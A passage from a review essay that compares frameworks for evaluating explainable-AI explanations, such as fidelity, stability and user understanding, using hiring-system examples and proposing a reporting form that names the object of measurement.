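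To test the scheme, Speith and Langer combined it with an older division between methods that use human participants and methods that don't, then sorted methods from an earlier review. They found examples of five of the six combinations, but none of measuring goals without participants. The scheme can accommodate many existing methods, but the exercise doesn't show that other researchers would sort them the same way. Their treatment of model size is questionable. They count it as a measure of understanding, on the grounds that people find small models easier to understand, but size is a fact about the model, and they cite evidence that some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones.

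The scheme separates opinions about an explanation from understanding of the system, two things that Hoffman's satisfaction scale adds together. It does not separate understanding of the system's outputs from understanding of the model. In a footnote, Speith and Langer say that their argument only requires people to understand "some aspect of a system", so a test about April's 17 points and a test about Ben's result would both count as measures of understanding.

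### Criteria that depend on one another

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) proposes a hierarchy of criteria, with examples from education. Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be faithful (high in fidelity) and intelligible. In their hierarchy, an explanation must be stable to be faithful and plausible to be intelligible. This could save evaluators work, because an explanation that failed a basic requirement would need no further tests.

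Both of these prerequisites have exceptions. Suppose a hiring model favours applicants whose surnames begin with A, and an accurate explanation gives the surname as the main reason for a high rank. The explanation is implausible, but anyone can understand it. Pinto and Paquette point out that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a fault in the model. Someone has to understand the explanation to notice the fault. Under the hierarchy, the explanation would be unintelligible and therefore useless, although an auditor like Sam would probably value it more than any other.

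Pinto and Paquette concede that an overfitted model, one that has learned noise in its training data, might have faithful but unstable explanations. A very simple model can have them too. If a system gives 8 points to everyone with at least three years of experience, applicants with 35 and 36 months will get different charts, and both will be accurate.

Pinto and Paquette call forward simulation a "very direct measurement of faithfulness" and also count it as a test of intelligibility. They reason that people can predict a model's outputs only if the explanation is accurate and they understand it. The false chart with April's swapped bars is a counterexample, since a careful reader would use it to predict 170 of 176 decisions correctly. A failing score is also ambiguous. If participants got 60 per cent of their predictions right, the explanation might be clear but false, or accurate but unreadable.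 Pinto and Paquette say that faithfulness and intelligibility are independent, so it is hard to see how one percentage could measure both.

They nevertheless plan to use it that way in a questionnaire about a neural network that detects students who game an algebra tutor. Participants see a grid of 24 features across five student actions, along with patterns from the network, and predict the network's output. The patterns come directly from the network, so wrong answers would mostly show that people had trouble reading them. Pinto and Paquette also acknowledge that plausibility can't be evaluated because the features have no meaningful names. The paper reports no results, so the hierarchy remains untested.

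### Parts of an explanation

In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) divide an explanation into four elements. In April's case, generation is the process that selects what to tell her, abstraction is the resulting list of features and numbers, format is the bar chart, and communication is what happens when she reads it. The researchers introduced this division because authors sometimes give one property two names when they measure it in two ways. For example, Carvalho and colleagues use "representativeness" for evaluations without users and "general and probable" for evaluations with them, although both terms concern how many cases the same causes explain.

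The division also helps to locate errors. Suppose the scoring program correctly computed 8 points for April's experience and 9 for her test, but the drawing program swapped the two numbers. A fidelity test on the list of numbers would miss the error, because it is in the format.

The 2023 framework by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collects 30 properties from 29 papers. Its definition of one property, understanding, covers interpreting the output, interpreting the explanation and forming a mental model that matches how the system works. The later healthcare review, with the same lead author, divided understanding into separate properties for outputs, explanations and the model's behaviour. The 2023 framework leaves experimental tasks out of its list of measurements, so it offers only questionnaires for measuring understanding.

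As an illustration, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. Evaluators would measure 17 properties and estimate statistically how these affect one another. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues draw some of the expected effects from earlier research but only infer others from the definitions, and they leave validation to future work.

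*Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations* describes the difficulties Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein met when they began putting this framework into practice. Most of the available metrics were designed for classification, and many work only for explanations that score features. Each explanation could take too many formats to test them all with users. Wardatzky and colleagues also warn that how well people appear to understand might depend on whether they rate how much an explanation helped them or answer questions before and after seeing it. Any thorough evaluation would face most of these problems, but they still make it unlikely that many teams will measure everything in the framework.

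Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately. These parts are the model and the algorithm that extracts information about it, the artefact that presents the information, and the way the system communicates it to people. Evaluators would test the technical parts mostly by computation and the rest with users. Sokol and Vogt compare this to software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then in groups, then as a complete application, and finally check whether it meets users' needs.

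They are right to separate correctness from effectiveness, because a correct explanation that nobody can use wastes effort, while an effective but incorrect one can do harm. For example, April's false chart would convince her to reapply two months too early.

Testing parts separately should also save work. Sokol and Vogt say that a new method for producing counterfactual explanations would need only computational tests, because researchers have already thoroughly tested this type of explanation with people. The evidence for this may be weaker than they suggest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 works on counterfactual explainers included an evaluation with humans. Sokol and Vogt also warn that the results of user studies may not carry over to other contexts.

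The parts can also affect one another. In Baer's experiment, the same heatmap format helped people when it was accurate but lost most of its value when only 70 per cent of the highlighted area was correct. A format that does well with accurate explanations should therefore also be tested with the errors that a real method makes. Sokol and Vogt's plan allows for this because it also has evaluators test the parts together, but they do not try it on a real system.

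### Criteria for different uses

Evaluators also have to choose which criteria to use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, argue that which criteria matter depends on what people want to do with the explanation. They compiled 12 criteria and six uses, then asked 35 XAI experts to rate from 1 to 5 how important each criterion was for each use. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as hiring. The table shows some of the average ratings across all five applications.

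| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |

Of the 12 criteria, completeness ranked last for supporting a decision and third for auditing. An explanation method that suits a hiring manager could therefore be a poor choice for Sam, and a single ranking of methods would mislead one of them. A second survey, of 32 crowd workers with investment experience, found no significant difference from the experts in how the criteria's importance varied between uses.

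These are opinions about what would help, and Liao and colleagues did not test whether explanations that meet the highly rated criteria lead to better decisions or audits. They found no significant difference between the five applications, but with about seven experts for each, they could easily have missed one. They also left out contesting a decision, which may be what April wants to do.

Their definition of completeness combines understanding an output with understanding the model. An explanation is complete if it covers everything the AI uses to give recommendations, or if it can "generalize to understand many AI recommendations". An explanation of April's score can cover everything that went into it without revealing how the system would score anyone else. If a manager rates completeness as unimportant, we can't tell which the manager considers unimportant, a full account of each score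 or general knowledge of the model.

### The Dagstuhl definitions

The participants in the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar started from Liao and colleagues' criteria. The report by Stumpf and colleagues lists what the participants thought was missing or poorly defined, including the distinction between evaluating a model and evaluating an explanation. However, the report's definitions of perceived and actual understanding don't make this distinction, since both cover the model, its outputs and the explanations together. Under each definition, the report states whether the data come from a human or a model and whether the measure is objective or subjective, but it has no entry for the object of measurement, although Speith's talk at the same seminar had proposed paying attention to it.

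As a result, "actual understanding" has several meanings in the report. In the advice on auditing, it means that the auditor understands the system, while in the plan for a study of a hiring system, it means that people have understood the explanations. The plan for a study of hospital triage includes an optional task in which nurses predict how urgent the AI will consider each patient, and their accuracy counts as understanding of the model's reasoning. Someone who understood every explanation but couldn't predict the system's decisions would have actual understanding under the hiring plan but not under the triage plan.

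Another problem with the triage plan is that nurses in the explanation groups would see an explanation for each new patient while making their predictions, so they might read the answer off it.

Broad definitions are reasonable in a list of everything worth measuring, but they cause problems when a study adopts one and reports a single score for it. Adding one line to each definition would be enough to specify whether it concerns understanding of the output, the model or the explanation.

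### One hiring study in three frameworks

The seminar's plan for a hiring study is useful for comparing frameworks. Participants would look at one of six interfaces for a system that screens applicants, then complete a questionnaire about satisfaction, trust and fairness. The researchers would also compute the fidelity and stability of the explanations. Stumpf and colleagues don't specify a task for measuring actual understanding, so the table below includes forward simulation without explanations shown. The table also lists Hoffman's scale for satisfaction and masking for fidelity, which are assumptions about what the researchers would use.

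| Measure | Speith and Langer | Pinto and Paquette | Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the most important features and see whether the output changes | Explanatory information | Weak evidence about faithfulness | Necessity, a quality of the explanation |
| Compare explanations for similar applicants | Explanatory information | Stability, a prerequisite for faithfulness | Continuity, a property of the explanation method |
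| Rate satisfaction | Explanatory information and understanding | No matching criterion | Satisfaction, part of user experience |
| Predict decisions about new applicants | Understanding | Faithfulness and intelligibility | Not in the list of measurements |
| Rate trust | Goals | No matching criterion | Trust, part of user experience |

Many researchers would report the result of the masking test as fidelity. Pinto and Paquette doubt that evaluations without participants can support any claims about faithfulness. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list this kind of test under necessity, meaning whether the output would change without the selected causes, and use other tests for correctness. Necessity is the most exact of these terms because masking shows only whether the output depends on the masked features.

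The frameworks differ more seriously on the prediction task. Suppose participants predict 60 per cent of the model's decisions correctly. A reviewer using Speith and Langer's scheme would record this as a result about people's understanding, while a reviewer following Pinto and Paquette would record it partly as a result about the fidelity of the explanations. If the two reviews reached different conclusions about whether the explanations were accurate, this one classification might be the reason. In all three frameworks, the reviewer would have to add that the task was about the model, since none of the categories specifies this.

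### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose standardising what authors report instead of how they classify their metrics. They examined eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and identified five recurring problems. Authors introduce metrics without stating which properties they are meant to measure, and report results without the context in which those results are valid. Few authors analyse how sensitive or stable a new metric is. Authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics, and many metrics have no accompanying code.

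Their remedy is a card that authors complete whenever they introduce a metric. It has 12 fields in four sections.

| Section | What authors fill in |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name of the metric; target properties, with references to their definitions; whether the evaluation is functional, human-grounded or application-grounded |
| Scope and context | Type of model and data, and whether explanations are local or global; assumptions |
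| Implementation and validation | Availability of code; evidence of validity; gaming risk; known failures |
| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics; which property takes priority if metrics disagree; limitations |

In the most original field, "Gaming risk", authors have to describe how an explanation method could score well without getting better at what the metric is supposed to measure. Gipiškis and Kurasova completed a card for the deletion metric, which tracks a model's confidence as a program removes the most important features. A method could game this metric by choosing features whose removal makes the image look unnatural. The model's confidence would then fall even if those features had little effect on the original output.

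Their example card also twice treats a high deletion score as good, which looks like a mistake. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so a good explanation, which makes confidence fall quickly, should have a low score. The card has no field for whether higher or lower scores are better, and adding one might have prevented this.

None of the card's fields records whether a test measures understanding of the output, the model or the explanation. The closest fields are the target property and the choice between local and global explanations. If a team entered "understanding", "human-grounded" and "local" for a new test, readers would learn that participants saw explanations of single outputs, but not whether the questions were about those outputs, the explanations, or what the model would do with other inputs. The card also has no dedicated fields for the task, the participants or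 the comparison condition, because Gipiškis and Kurasova designed it for metrics rather than whole studies.

They describe the card as a minimal standard that cannot show whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another. They suggest introducing it at workshops first and adding it to the reproducibility checklists that conferences already use. So far they have shown that they can complete a card themselves, but not that other authors would do so accurately or that cards make results easier to compare.

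*Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a different card, which documents an explanation method and its results on selected criteria. A company could publish a card for its method and another for its metric without reporting what any applicant or manager understood.

### A sample report entry

A study with participants needs a reporting form that covers the test as well as the metric. The entry below is for an invented study of the scoring system that gives 2 points per year of experience and 1 point per test mark.

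| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object | The model: the rule that turns experience and test marks into a decision |
| Criterion | Demonstrated understanding |
| Definition | The ability to predict the system's decisions about applicants the participant has not seen before |
| Metric | Percentage of 20 decisions predicted correctly; the system invites ten of the 20 applicants, so guessing gives 50 per cent on average |
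| Task | Participants study the applications and scores of eight people, with accurate bar charts. The researchers remove this material and show 20 new applications without scores or charts. Participants answer "invite" or "reject" for each |
| Participants | 128 hiring managers, 64 per group; years of experience in recruitment; results of short tests of AI knowledge and data analysis |
| Comparison condition | The same task and the same eight applications and scores, but no bar charts |

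The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. If the 20 applicants include all six whose results a careful reader of the swapped chart would get wrong, that reader would score 70 per cent, compared with about 97 per cent on cases drawn at random. Researchers who include such cases should say so under "Task", because the same explanation would look much better if another team tested it on random cases.

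The participants field follows a recommendation in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) that studies report people's expertise in the domain, in AI and in data analysis. The survey found that most studies record only how much people say they know, and it recommends adding more objective indicators. With 64 people per group, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points.

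The comparison condition is needed because people may work out this rule from the applications and scores alone, as participants without explanations probably did in the restaurant study. If both groups scored 85 per cent, the managers would understand the model well, but the bar charts would not have improved their understanding.

Each measure needs its own entry. If the same study also asked managers whether the charts were easy to read, the entry for that measure would list the explanation as the object and perceived understanding as the criterion. If the researchers then combined the two results into one "understanding" score, their own report would show the mismatch. Entries also let readers compare studies that match only in part. If a second study had the same object and definition but kept the charts on the screen during the test, its entry would show the different task, and readers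 could take that into account.

### One vocabulary or several declared definitions

Authors who use this form can define a criterion however they like, provided they write the definition down. Longo and colleagues regard a written definition as the minimum. Their manifesto lists 27 open problems in XAI, including the ambiguity of terms such as "explainability", "transparency" and "understanding". They report that some researchers, including Krishnan and Lipton, consider attempts to define these terms futile, counterproductive or unnecessary, and that others propose explicit definitions. Longo and colleagues would prefer to define the terms "once and for all", after collecting existing uses, comparing them and judging them by agreed standards.

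A fixed vocabulary would make studies easier to find and combine. The healthcare reviewers had to read the questions or tasks in 82 studies because they could not rely on the names the studies used. If each study only declared its own definition, reviewers would still draw up a common list and match each study to it, as they do now.

But some disagreements about terms are disagreements about what makes an explanation good. Nauta and Dembinsky's teams differ over whether two models that give the same outputs should always have the same explanations. A committee could decide which of their requirements to call "consistency", but researchers would still disagree about whether a good explanation has to meet that requirement. A fixed term may also be too broad, as the Dagstuhl definitions of understanding are, and one official definition might suit credit notices but be wrong for audits. Shanklin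 and colleagues argue that fidelity needs different specifications for different purposes, and want researchers to state their choices so that they can justify and compare them.

Older papers would also keep their old terms, and authors might ignore the new ones. Nauta's Co-12 and Dembinsky's VXAI both organise the field's criteria, so researchers now have to translate between them.

Declared definitions avoid these problems but create more work for readers, and they can be too vague to help. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) compared published definitions of XAI, explanation and explainability, and found that "system", "decision" and "model" were among the most frequent words in all three sets. An author could define "understanding" as understanding the system without making clear whether this includes its outputs. Authors can also choose a definition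 after seeing their results, unless they register it in advance.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) argues that a problem statement must specify what researchers are explaining and to whom, but need not be purely mathematical, especially where human judgment is involved.

A fixed vocabulary seems most practical for the object of measurement, because it needs only three terms ("output", "model" and "explanation") and researchers can agree on them without agreeing on what makes an explanation good. For criteria such as fidelity, where researchers have reasons to want different things, authors could cite a definition from a published list and state any departure from it. Gipiškis and Kurasova's card already requires references to definitions, so adding a field for the object would combine both approaches. Authors would have a little more work, and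 reviewers would have to check that the named object is the one the questions were about.
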